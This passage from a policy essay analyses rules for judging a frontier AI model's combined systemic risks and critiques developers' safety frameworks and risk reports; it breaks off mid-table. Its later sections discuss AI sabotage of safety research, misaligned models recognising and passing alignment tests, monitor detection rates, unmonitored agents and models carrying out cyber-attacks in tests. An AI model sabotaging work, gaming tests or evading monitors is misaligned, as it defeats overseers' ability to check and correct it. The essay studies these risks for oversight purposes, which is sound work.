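- No single harm always decides the result.

The method of dividing by the worst score broke the third condition when version C reversed the order of A and B.

Arrow's theorem is less of a problem when ranking options by harms than by votes. A voter who always decides the outcome is a dictator, but harms have no claim to equal treatment, so a developer could reasonably rank model versions by expected deaths and use money only to break ties. Taken literally, though, this rule would require the developer to choose a version that reduced expected deaths by one in a million years, even if it caused €1 trillion more in damage.

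Scoring each harm doesn't help by itself. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when each scale measures amounts, not just order, if the scales can't be compared with each other. Avoiding that result requires comparing the scales in some way, and different rules require different comparisons. To add harms up, a developer must know how a change in one compares with a change in another, for instance how many euros of damage are as bad as one more death. To judge a model by its worst harm, the developer only needs to know which harm is at the higher level, for instance whether a "critical" biological risk is worse than a "critical" cyber risk. The second comparison is easier to make, but a rule based on it ignores every harm except the worst.

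Sen also explored what people can conclude from partial comparisons. If one version is at least as safe as another on every harm and safer on at least one, it is safer overall under any positive weights. In other cases, a rough exchange rate may be enough. Suppose one version causes 10 more expected deaths than another but €1 billion less in expected damage. The version with more deaths has the lower total harm at any value below €100 million per death, so the developer doesn't have to choose between a British value of about €2.5 million and an American one of about €12 million. If the difference in damage were only €50 million, the order would change at €5 million per death, and the developer would have to defend a particular value.

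## What rule should decide on the overall risk?

The invented developer needs a rule for deciding from its four risk estimates whether the model as a whole is acceptable. The estimates are 0.6 in 10,000 per year for biological harm, 0.8 for cyber offence, 0.5 for loss of control and 0.4 for harmful manipulation, which add up to 2.3 in 10,000. Suppose again that these figures are final and, for now, that every catastrophe is equally bad. The developer could choose among at least five rules, which lead to different decisions about this model.

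### Every risk must pass

The least demanding rule is to accept a model if each risk is within its own limit. The invented model passes because all four figures are below 1 in 10,000. In effect, the developer judges the model only by the risk closest to its limit, which here is cyber offence.

This rule doesn't require a common scale for comparing harms as different as an epidemic and a stolen election. It also doesn't let lower risk for some people justify higher risk for others. If the developer derived its limits from an acceptable total risk, staying within all of them also keeps the total acceptable.

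Without such a total, the rule can favour the more dangerous of two models. Suppose one model has four risks of 0.99 in 10,000 each, while another has a single risk of 1.01 in 10,000. The rule accepts the first, although its risks total 3.96 in 10,000, and rejects the second. These figures are invented too, but the problem arises whenever a model has several risks just below their limits.

### Every risk must pass and the total must fit a budget

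A developer can also require that the sum of the risks not exceed a fixed budget. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, the invented model fails. For it to pass, the developer would have to cut the total risk by 1.3 in 10,000, which is as much as cyber offence and loss of control contribute together.

This budget makes the individual limits of 1 in 10,000 redundant, because if the four risks add up to at most 1 in 10,000, none of them can be above 1 in 10,000. An individual limit matters only if it is tighter than the budget. For example, the developer might allow at most 0.5 in 10,000 for biological harm because it could kill the most people.

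A budget limits the total risk, however the individual risks are related or divided. Its main weakness is that the least reliable estimate may decide the result. Suppose the developer's budget is 2.5 in 10,000 and its experts believe the risk from loss of control could be anywhere from 0.05 to 5 in 10,000. With the other risks added, the total is between 1.85 and 6.8 in 10,000, so the decision on the model depends on one guess. Somebody also has to choose the budget, and the same budget would apply to a model that helps to develop vaccines and one that mostly writes advertisements.

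### The whole must be at least as safe as a reference

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Under this rule, engineers can accept an increase in one risk if they reduce others by at least as much. A driverless metro removes driver errors but adds software failures. If no single risk were allowed to increase, a city could not introduce a driverless metro even if it would save lives.

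The invented developer could use an older model with a total risk of 3 in 10,000 as the reference. All figures in this comparison are invented.

| Systemic risk | Older model, per year | New model, per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.3 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 | +0.3 |
| Cyber offence | 1.6 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | −0.8 |
| Loss of control | 0.3 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | +0.2 |
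| Harmful manipulation | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 | −0.4 |
| Total | 3 in 10,000 | 2.3 in 10,000 | −0.7 |

The new model passes, although its biological risk has doubled. It would still pass if that risk were 1.3 in 10,000, well above the developer's limit for a single risk. The new model is safer than the older one, but the developer should not have accepted the older one, because its cyber offence risk exceeded that limit.

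GAMAB prevents the slow increase that a limit on added risk allows, because no model may have a higher total risk than its reference. But a single risk can still grow from one model to the next. The successor to the invented model could have a biological risk of 1.9 in 10,000, as long as its other three risks totaled no more than 0.4 in 10,000.

The developer may also have measured the fall in one risk better than the rise in another. It might have good evidence that cyber risk fell by 0.8 but only a guess that loss-of-control risk rose by 0.2. If the true rise were 1, the new model's total would be 3.1 in 10,000, making it more dangerous than the old one.

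The comparison also assumes that the new model replaces the old one. If the developer keeps selling both, and neither takes users or attackers from the other, their combined risk is 5.3 in 10,000.

The principle "globally at least equivalent", cited by Ziosi and colleagues, goes further if it lets an organisation count risk reductions outside the product. The invented developer might pay for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. If this made attacks that used the model less likely to succeed, the developer could include that directly in its estimate of the biological risk. But it might also want to pay for safer roads and set the lives saved against the risk from its model, which could reduce deaths overall without making the model any safer.

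### Benefits must outweigh the total risk

Under a benefit-risk test, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits are greater than its expected harm. The previous three rules don't take benefits into account. People decide about many dangerous things by weighing benefits against risks. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of speed limits. Lower limits would prevent accidents, but people don't want to drive everywhere at five kilometres per hour.

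A benefit-risk test can also be stricter than a risk budget. A model with a total risk of 0.9 in 10,000 would fit a budget of 1 in 10,000, but it could fail a benefit-risk test if safer products can do everything it does.

To apply the test, the invented developer needs to know how likely and how severe each catastrophe would be. Suppose the model gives its users €500 million of value per year beyond what they pay for it. If each catastrophe would cost €1 trillion, the expected harm is €230 million per year and the model passes. If a biological catastrophe would instead kill 5 million people on average, at the earlier invented value of €10 million per death, the expected harm is about €3.2 billion per year and the model fails.

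The developer must also know what its users would do without the model. If they could get €400 million of the benefit from an existing product that adds no such risk, only the remaining €100 million depends on the release. That is less than the expected harm, which is €230 million even with the lower figure for biological catastrophes. A developer that counts the model's full benefit, but only the risk it adds to a world with many similar models, is using different baselines for benefit and risk.

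By itself, the test sets no upper limit on risk. If a model brought benefits of €100 billion per year, the test would allow an almost 10% yearly chance of a €1 trillion catastrophe. Errors are also likely to favour release. A developer can see within weeks how much people like its model, but may sell it for years without learning whether its estimate of the risk of a rare catastrophe was right.

### A panel judges the whole profile

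A developer could also give all the evidence to a group of people who decide without a formula whether the whole is acceptable, and explain their decision. These people can notice things that a sum leaves out. To judge the invented model, they would need to know more than its four estimates:

- how wide the range around each estimate is, and whether it comes from experiments or from guesses
- how much of the total depends on one cause, such as theft of the model's weights
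- how many people each catastrophe would affect, and whether anyone could reverse the damage
- what the model offers that safer products do not
- how quickly the developer could restrict or withdraw the model if it turned out to be wrong.

Two competent panels could still disagree. One might reject the invented model from the earlier example because theft accounts for half of its risk. The other might accept it because the developer can withdraw it within an hour, although withdrawal would not affect a stolen copy. Both could give reasons, and without agreed criteria no outsider could show that either had made a mistake. A panel's judgment also tends to reflect the views of whoever chose its members.

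The developer can test a panel before relying on it. It could show the members several invented risk profiles, have each member write down a verdict on each profile before any discussion, and check whether the verdicts are consistent. If the members reject a total risk of 2.3 in 10,000 for a rival's model but accept it for the developer's own, the developer should find other members.

### How medical device makers judge overall risk

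The closest established precedent is ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It requires manufacturers to judge each risk that remains after safeguards, and then the overall remaining risk. Like the Code, the standard lets manufacturers decide how much risk is acceptable, but it requires them to set objective criteria (ISO, 2019).

Judging the overall risk is useful even if every individual risk has been found acceptable. According to BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, several small risks can combine into an unexpectedly large one. For example, a manufacturer may use the same safeguard against two independent risks. Each risk may look acceptable separately, but the manufacturer may find it unacceptable to rely on one safeguard for both. An AI equivalent is a single filter that screens biological, cyber and manipulation requests.

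#### What they review and who does it

In the previous edition of the standard, manufacturers first compared the overall risk with their criteria and considered benefits only if the risk did not meet them. It was unclear which criteria they should use, or whether they could consider benefits in the first step. The 2019 edition replaced the two steps with a single evaluation, in which manufacturers must consider the contributions of all residual risks and judge them together "in relation to the benefits of the intended use". This applies to every device, even if each individual risk is acceptable.

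The accompanying guidance, ISO/TR 24971, offers several methods without recommending one. In *ISO 14971:2019*, Bills (2021), with more than 20 years in the group that maintains the standard, recommends giving the decision to a team of medical professionals with current experience of the device, experienced designers, experts in liability insurance, and risk specialists who did not work on the project. He says the team should first read the entire risk file and the documentation of comparable devices. He also likes to put all the risks on one chart so that the team can see where they cluster.

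The manufacturer must write down its method and criteria for the overall risk before the evaluation. The guidance allows these criteria to differ from those for single risks, though both must follow from the manufacturer's policy on acceptable risk. Different criteria make sense because a limit on how often a device may cause a burn of a given severity, for example, isn't enough to judge whether a device that rarely causes burns, sometimes gives false alarms and occasionally fails to start is acceptable as a whole.

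If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer can add safeguards, change the device or restrict its use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients. If none of this is enough, BSI concludes that the manufacturer must abandon development. The manufacturer must also tell users about significant remaining risks, so that they can choose another device.

#### An artificial heart

Bills illustrates the weighing with an early mechanical heart. About 40% of patients who used it died, which would normally be unacceptable, but 70% died without it. American regulators eventually cleared the device. Less than a year later, a competitor introduced one with a death rate of 30%. The first device was no more dangerous than before, but its manufacturer had to withdraw it until it could match the new standard.

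The competitor's safer product made the test stricter, whereas the competitor clauses in some AI frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards because of a more dangerous rival.

Bills argues that nobody can express benefit as a single number, because it consists of many independent factors, including the type of benefit, its size, how likely a patient is to experience it and how long it lasts. Manufacturers and regulators therefore explain their conclusions in writing. His own example, which compares 40% with 70%, is an exception because benefit and risk are both measured in deaths and concern the same patients.

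#### What does not carry over to AI

A medical device has an intended use, so its manufacturer knows roughly who will use it and for what. The standard also defines benefit narrowly, as a positive effect on a person's health, on the management of patients or on public health. Profit does not count, nor does convenience for someone who isn't ill. A frontier model may help with tasks as different as cancer research, homework and advertising, so anyone adapting the standard to such models would first have to decide which of these benefits count.

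The rules of evidence would also cause trouble. Medtech Insight's *Benefit-Risk Is Front-And-Center In Latest Revision Of International Risk Management Standard* quotes a draft of the guidance, which advised manufacturers to leave out "purely theoretical risks and benefits" and rely on objective evidence. For AI, this would sensibly stop a developer from counting diseases that its model might cure one day. But it could also exclude the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, since nobody has seen one. The Code's recitals instead stress the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists can't yet fully assess.

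### A similar step in the European AI standard

European standards bodies are writing their own standard for managing AI risks, EN 18228, which has a similar step. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has one section on setting criteria for residual risk, another on setting them for overall residual risk, and a separate clause on evaluating overall residual risk. It requires objective criteria but doesn't set acceptable levels of risk.

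The AI draft's headings largely follow the order of those in ISO 14971. However, the medical standard has a section on benefit-risk analysis for single risks that fail their criteria, and the AI draft has no section with that title. Benefits could still be considered elsewhere in the process.

The draft supports Article 9 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. That article also requires both the individual and the overall residual risks to be acceptable. If the overall risk is unacceptable, the provider may not put the system on the market, according to VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026). But general-purpose models with systemic risk fall under Article 55, so a frontier developer couldn't show that it meets its obligations just by following EN 18228, though it could still borrow the two-step structure.

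The text may also change. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) invites comments from the German public until 11 November 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists a publication date of 30 March 2027.

### Which rules fit the Code?

The next table compares the rules with Measure 4.1 of the Code, which requires each individual risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. The verdicts are for the invented model, with each rule applied on its own.

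| Rule | Verdict on the invented model | Does it satisfy Measure 4.1 alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk passes | Accept | Only if the developer can show that these limits also keep the total acceptable |
| Every risk passes and the total is at most 1 in 10,000 | Reject | Yes, if the developer can justify the limits and the budget |
| At least as safe as an older model at 3 in 10,000 | Accept | No, because a single risk could exceed its limit |
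| Benefits outweigh the total risk | Depends on severity and on the alternatives | No, for the same reason |
| A panel judges the whole | Depends on the panel | No, unless the panel applies criteria set in advance and also judges each risk |

The wording seems to bar a developer from offsetting an unacceptable risk by reducing others. If the biological risk were 1.3 in 10,000 and the limit were 1 in 10,000, the model would fail however much safer it had become in other ways. The Code's comparison with a "safe reference model" supports this reading. In the text Zacherl reproduces, a developer makes that comparison separately for each risk, so lower cyber risk can't make a model "similarly safe" on biology.

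A developer might try to get around this by writing the offset into its criteria, for example by declaring a biological risk of up to 2 in 10,000 acceptable whenever the total is below 3. But it would still have to justify how its criteria ensure that *each* risk is acceptable, and a fall in cyber risk is no reason to think that a higher biological risk has become acceptable. The developer could also cite a recital encouraging "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means". In context, this recital encourages more efficient safety methods, and it would be a stretch to read it as permission to exchange one risk for another.

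Measure 4.1 does not, however, forbid a developer from offsetting an increase in one risk with a decrease in another if both the increased risk and the total stay acceptable. In the earlier comparison, the new model has twice the biological risk of the old one, but still only 0.6 in 10,000. Forbidding all such increases would be unfortunate, because some safeguards reduce one risk while raising another. For example, giving security researchers access to a less restricted model may help them fix many flaws while slightly raising the chance that someone steals the model.

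Rules that are inadequate on their own can therefore still serve as tests of the overall risk, once each individual risk has passed. The safest way to combine them is to let each additional test reject a model but never overturn a rejection. A panel could then reject a model that is within its risk budget if too much of the total depends on one filter, but it couldn't approve a model that exceeds the budget. This reduces the harm a biased panel can do, but it sometimes means rejecting a model that deserved an exception.

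### Do benefits count under the AI Act?

The Act doesn't specify whether a model's benefits can make its systemic risks acceptable. Some of the best evidence comes from Article 9, which covers high-risk systems. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found that the wording of the Commission's original draft closely followed European medical device law. That law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without harming the benefit-risk ratio, but the draft left out the condition about the benefit-risk ratio. The European Parliament proposed that providers weigh safety measures against a system's potential benefits. The final Act omits that wording, which suggests that the legislators chose not to include such a test, although it doesn't show why.

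The Act's definition of risk also favours a narrow reading, because it covers only harm. Ziosi and colleagues contrast two traditions in risk management. Safety standards based on ISO/IEC Guide 51 deal only with harm, as the Act does, while in ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, risk covers opportunities as well as losses. The Code adds that its measures should be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

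The case for counting benefits starts from the word "acceptable", since people rarely accept a risk without asking what they get for it. The Act also aims to promote innovation and the use of AI as well as to protect people. Teichmann, who is also writing about high-risk systems, takes the Act to mean that society may tolerate some remaining risk given a system's usefulness (*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*). The Code recognises the value of preserving useful abilities, for instance by reducing biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Measure 4.1 lists the information that a developer must "at least" consider, which leaves room for other information.

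These arguments support some uses of benefits better than others. The passage on biomedical capabilities is about choosing a precise safeguard over a crude one. It helps a developer that could block 50 dangerous questions instead of all of virology, but not one that wants to release a model whose risk is still too high. Benefits may also influence where a developer sets its limits, as they do when a society decides how much danger from electricity or traffic it will accept. Invoking benefits after a finished model has failed its test is much harder to justify. The narrow reading doesn't allow it, and even under the broad one the developer would have to describe a test that weighs benefits in its framework beforehand.

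A developer's own costs differ from benefits to other people. In 2010, the Commission objected to a version of ISO 14971 that let manufacturers consider the cost of reducing a risk. The standard then had to include an instruction for manufacturers in Europe to ignore economic considerations. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, some consultants responded by advising clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. The two scholars would rather let companies weigh costs against safety openly, in a way that favours safety, because a ban that companies evade in private makes their decisions harder to check. The same reasoning applies to benefits, because if developers are going to consider a model's usefulness anyway, a regulator learns more when they write it down.

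Fundamental rights are the most difficult case. Prinzie imagines an AI system that wrongly denies a student a place on a course in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on an EU-funded standards forum. She argues that the system's benefits typically can't compensate for infringing a fundamental right. Teichmann leaves more room for balancing, but says it requires political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

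### Who bears the risk and who gains

According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, medical device regulators consider a device safe when its benefits outweigh its risks, although patients often expect it not to harm them at all. The regulators' definition is easier to defend when the same person bears the risks and receives the benefits. A patient offered an artificial heart, for example, would bear its risks and gain any extra years of life, and can refuse the operation.

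Someone using a frontier model to carry out a biological attack could kill people who have never heard of the model. Those people haven't consented to the risk and can't avoid it by choosing another product. Economists sometimes approve of a change if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do so. That standard is a weak justification for accepting this risk, because people who are killed can't be compensated.

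A limit on the risk to each person can't replace a limit on the catastrophe as a whole, because the risk to each outsider can be tiny even when the catastrophe would kill millions. Suppose a biological catastrophe would kill 5 million of the world's 8 billion people and has a yearly chance of 0.6 in 10,000. An average person's chance of dying in it is then about 1 in 27 million per year, well inside the British safety regulator's broadly acceptable region. But there are still 300 expected deaths per year, all of them concentrated in a rare disaster.

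People who never use a model may also benefit from it. It could protect them by speeding up vaccine research, or make hospitals safer by finding security flaws. The developer should count these benefits according to how much they help the people at risk. Savings for a law firm in Paris, for example, do little for a village in a poor country that an epidemic would hit hardest.

Who makes the decision matters for the same reason. Fraser and Bello y Villarino call for regulators to guide decisions about acceptable risk and for affected groups to have a say in them. The Code requires a developer to disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decision to proceed, and the recitals recognise the importance of involving civil society in understanding a model's effects. But the developer doesn't have to give any of these people a say in the decision, so it could satisfy the disclosure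 requirement by reporting that no outsider had any influence.

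## What have developers argued so far, and does it hold up?

Developers set out their rules for acceptable risk in safety frameworks and apply them to models in risk reports and system cards, the documents that accompany a release. Their public arguments mostly deal with one risk at a time. Anthropic has also claimed that its activities as a whole are worth their risks, but it reached that conclusion by pointing to benefits, without first adding up the risks.

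### What the safety frameworks promise

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, compared twelve companies' frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest standard. Vague wording such as "may consider" lowered the score. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

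Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision any company had adopted for each criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, the area that includes acceptance criteria.

Meta scored 22% on setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, while the other nine companies scored below 10%. No company stated the probability above which a harm of a given severity would be unacceptable, and none documented a process for choosing one. The next table lists the main tests in six developers' frameworks as they stood in 2025.

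| Developer | What the company wants to prevent | Test for safeguards, or for stopping | Score for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models above tiered capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe | Below 10% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm" at critical capability levels | Security levels matched to capability; no explicit acceptance criterion for misalignment | Below 10% |
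| Meta | Listed catastrophic outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | Risk falls to "moderate levels" | 22% |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; further development halts at the Critical level | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse | The company "may" shut a system down temporarily if risks are "material and unjustifiable" | 13% |
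| Mistral AI | No published framework, despite a promise in 2024 | None published | Not scored |

Each of these tests applies to a single risk, and none includes a numerical safety margin. Most companies also left out at least one risk that a total would need to include. Only Google DeepMind covered all four areas the researchers looked for: weapons, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Most of the others didn't explain why they had excluded a risk.

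The definitions of severe harm would also make totals hard to compare across companies. xAI's figures equate one death with $10 million in damage. OpenAI's figures are vaguer, but either 2,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage would meet its definition, which implies $100 million per death. Under these definitions, a much smaller financial loss counts as severe at xAI than at OpenAI.

The scores measure written commitments, so a careful company with a short framework may score lower than a careless one with a long framework. They also don't measure whether thresholds are in the right place, so a company could score well for defining a capability threshold that is far too high. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it has since replaced.

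### Reasons for not stating a number

In its framework, Google DeepMind set no explicit acceptance criteria for its misalignment levels, which cover models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend, because it described those levels as exploratory and illustrative. Cohere left nuclear risks and self-replicating AI out of its framework because it considered studies of their likelihood immature. Meta hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on how to quantify risks and benefits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes all three companies on these points.

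In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic wrote that it sometimes roughly estimates expected harm and sometimes reasons informally about which threats are both highly likely and highly damaging. It called novel biological weapons "an inherently uncertain threat model".

These are good reasons to publish a wide range instead of a precise estimate, but weaker reasons not to state a limit. A company doesn't need to know how risky its model is to decide that it won't accept more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some catastrophe. Another problem with Cohere's reasoning is that if nobody has good evidence about how likely a harm is, the company doesn't know that the harm is unlikely enough to ignore.

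Developers also have a legal incentive to stay vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A company that promised to keep jailbreaks below 1% could visibly break that promise, so it would be much easier to fine than one that promised "appropriate" safeguards. No framework in the evaluation scored above 10% for measurable thresholds on safeguards against misuse.

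### Anthropic's judgement on the whole

In its February report, Anthropic covered everything the company does, including models only its employees use, and gave a verdict on each of four threats.

| Threat | Verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research that speeds up AI or other fields too quickly | Very low |
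| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

It then argued that its continued development and release of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". For the benefits, it relied on its ability as a leading AI company to promote useful applications, show other companies that safety practices are workable, and inform governments and the public. It gave as examples its model training and auditing methods that others now use, its support for California's AI safety law, and the more than 10,000 scientists who had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.

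This is a benefit-risk test applied to the company, and its advantage is that it counts all of the company's models together. But its first premise is only that each of the four risks is low. To use invented figures, if "low" means at most 1 in 1,000 per year, the four risks could add up to 4 in 1,000. If it means at most 1 in 100,000, the total is at most 4 in 100,000. Readers can't tell from the report which figure is closer to the actual risk.

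This ambiguity matters more because the harm is so severe. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, both far worse than the 1,000-death attack the invented developer wanted to prevent. If a catastrophe killed half of the world's 8 billion people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would mean 400,000 expected deaths per year, which many people would not call low.

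Anthropic did not quantify the benefits either, and some would remain if it stopped building the most capable models. It could still publish safety research and advise governments, though probably with less influence and without first-hand knowledge of the newest systems. The company acknowledged that there are other ways to do good, and that it would have to rely more on this part of its argument if risks rose. It also said that its work may speed up AI development elsewhere, an exception it could not yet analyse well.

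The report covers four threats but has no separate section on cyber offence or harmful manipulation, both of which the Code requires a developer to assess. Anthropic said the report wasn't meant to cover every regulatory requirement and that it would use other documents for the rest. The AI Office may therefore have received a fuller argument than the public has.

#### Sabotage as a multiplier

In the February report, Anthropic makes a rare attempt to describe how risks depend on each other. It gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the probability of another global catastrophe by half or more, for example by corrupting safety research, so the harm from sabotage depends on how likely the other catastrophe already was.

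Suppose there is a 1% chance of successful sabotage, which would raise the probability of another catastrophe by half. If that probability is 1% without sabotage, sabotage adds 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5 in 10,000. If it is 10%, sabotage adds 5 in 10,000. These figures are invented, but the added risk always depends on the probability of the other catastrophe, so a team can't rate sabotage risk as very low without an estimate from the teams that study the other threats. Anthropic rates these risks in words, so outsiders can't do this calculation.

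#### Marginal and "absolute" risk

For each threat, Anthropic considers how much risk its systems add to the risk from other developers. It also considers what it calls the absolute risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The absolute risk is neither Anthropic's own risk nor a forecast for the industry, since other developers may be less careful.

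It is still useful for a company to ask what would happen if every developer behaved as it does, because it then can't excuse its own risk by pointing to its competitors. Anthropic's "absolute" assessment would be more informative if the company said how many developers it had in mind, since the total risk grows with that number.

### A limit that depends on competitors

Anthropic based the February report on version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards because of a competitor's model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic justified this on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

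Semafor reported in February 2026 that the rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Two models with the same abilities, filters and estimated risk could therefore get different verdicts on whether that risk is acceptable, because one developer is in the lead and the other is in a close race.

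The argument for this rule is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little. Its customers would move to a competitor, and the most capable models would come from companies that do less safety research.

However, every company in the race can use the same reasoning. If four developers are close together, none has a significant lead, so such a rule wouldn't require any of them to pause, even if all four agreed that their models were too dangerous. The companies could avoid this by each committing to pause if the other three did. The Code's test also doesn't vary with a company's place in the race.

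### How the February verdicts fared

Within six months, outsiders and Anthropic itself had found problems with two of the four arguments. The first of these arguments, on automated research, took up about five pages, compared with about 45 for sabotage. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material and concluded, in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The claim could still be true, but a developer that has to justify its conclusion must also support it adequately.

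The second problem concerned known biological weapons. In February, Anthropic listed classifiers that screen conversations in real time among the protections that kept this risk very low. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in August that the classifiers had not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The February conclusion therefore relied on a safeguard with a large gap that the company hadn't noticed.

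The gap may have caused little danger, because contractors are less likely than the general public to include someone who wants to build a weapon. At an invented rate of one serious request for help with an attack per 100 million chats, the unfiltered chats would contain one or two. But the company's tests of how well the classifiers resist attempts to evade them could not have revealed the gap, because they measure what happens when a classifier is running.

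Four arguments are too few to give a reliable error rate, but with two serious problems among them, a developer can't easily assume that its next argument has only a 1% chance of being flawed.

Some of the evidence about sabotage was also weaker than you would expect from such a detailed argument. Anthropic used a language model to monitor its coding agents for misaligned actions. The monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks. It also caught all five attacks that researchers had edited into real work records, but that result is compatible at 95% confidence with a true detection rate of only 55%. For more than 90% of employees, the monitor ran on at least 10% of code changes and commands. If it examined 30% of all harmful actions, for example, and caught 91% of those, it would catch only 27% overall. Anthropic also had other protections, including human review of code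 before it entered shared systems.

#### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic revised two capability thresholds between its February and August reports, according to the August *Risk Report* (2026). The one for automated AI research is now set at double the pace of progress before AI sped it up, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached this threshold but was less confident than before. Its best tests using set tasks no longer helped much because models had reached the top of the scale, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

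OpenAI's 2025 framework set a comparable threshold much higher, at a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A year's worth of progress would take six months at Anthropic's threshold and about ten weeks at OpenAI's. The two companies may attach different duties to their thresholds, but neither figure follows from a published limit on the probability of harm.

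The second change concerned novel weapons. The description used to cover models that could significantly help attackers, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects that the new description is strictly harder to meet and assumes that a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that matters. He also points out that in its policy Anthropic called the change a revision, but in the model's system card it called the same change a clarification.

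A narrower threshold can be an improvement if research shows that expertise is the main obstacle. In the hypothetical biological chain, a developer could justify the change by showing that other kinds of help barely raise the chance of a successful attack. Without that evidence, a model can pass a test it would previously have failed, even though neither the model nor the danger has changed.

### The argument that misalignment risk is low

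In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. SiliconANGLE attributes the change to recent incidents in which the company's models carried out cyber-attacks during tests. In its earlier risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April, Anthropic had called the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and had written that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

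The August argument is closer to a formal safety case than anything in the February report. It covers two models in particular, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily. Anthropic built the argument from eight claims, which include the following:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.
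- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has discovered, is very unlikely.
- If such misalignment does exist, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.
- The company has considered the important ways in which misalignment could cause harm.

Anthropic doesn't have to claim that any one of these is certain, because a catastrophe requires several failures. Suppose that "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that undiscovered misalignment exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would contain it. The chance of misalignment that safeguards fail to contain is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 80 in 10,000. To bring the risk of catastrophe down to 1 in 10,000, Anthropic would also have to show that a misaligned, uncontained model would cause one in no more than 1 case in 80. That would depend mostly on the claim about covert capabilities,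 which new models could quickly weaken.

Anthropic supports the second claim with experience from earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of the actual training process, and tests of the finished models. It judges that each of these alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but that together they make it "very unlikely". This is reasonable if one source of evidence can be wrong without the others being wrong too.

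Passing alignment tests may be weak evidence that a model is aligned if misaligned models can recognise the tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would always pass. If a misaligned model would pass a quarter of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 6%. If it recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18%. Anthropic lists greater awareness of testing among the limitations of its argument, along with stronger covert capabilities and sudden changes as models grow.

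The argument also relies on monitoring. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists disclosures from the August report, including an instance of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Like the classifier gap, this was a failure to apply a safeguard, and a test of the monitoring system's accuracy would not have detected it.

### Separate verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, five weeks after the August report. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a separate verdict on each main risk. The next table shows what has to be true for the evidence to support each verdict, and how each verdict depends on others.

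| Risk | Anthropic's conclusion | Premise behind it | Dependence on another verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
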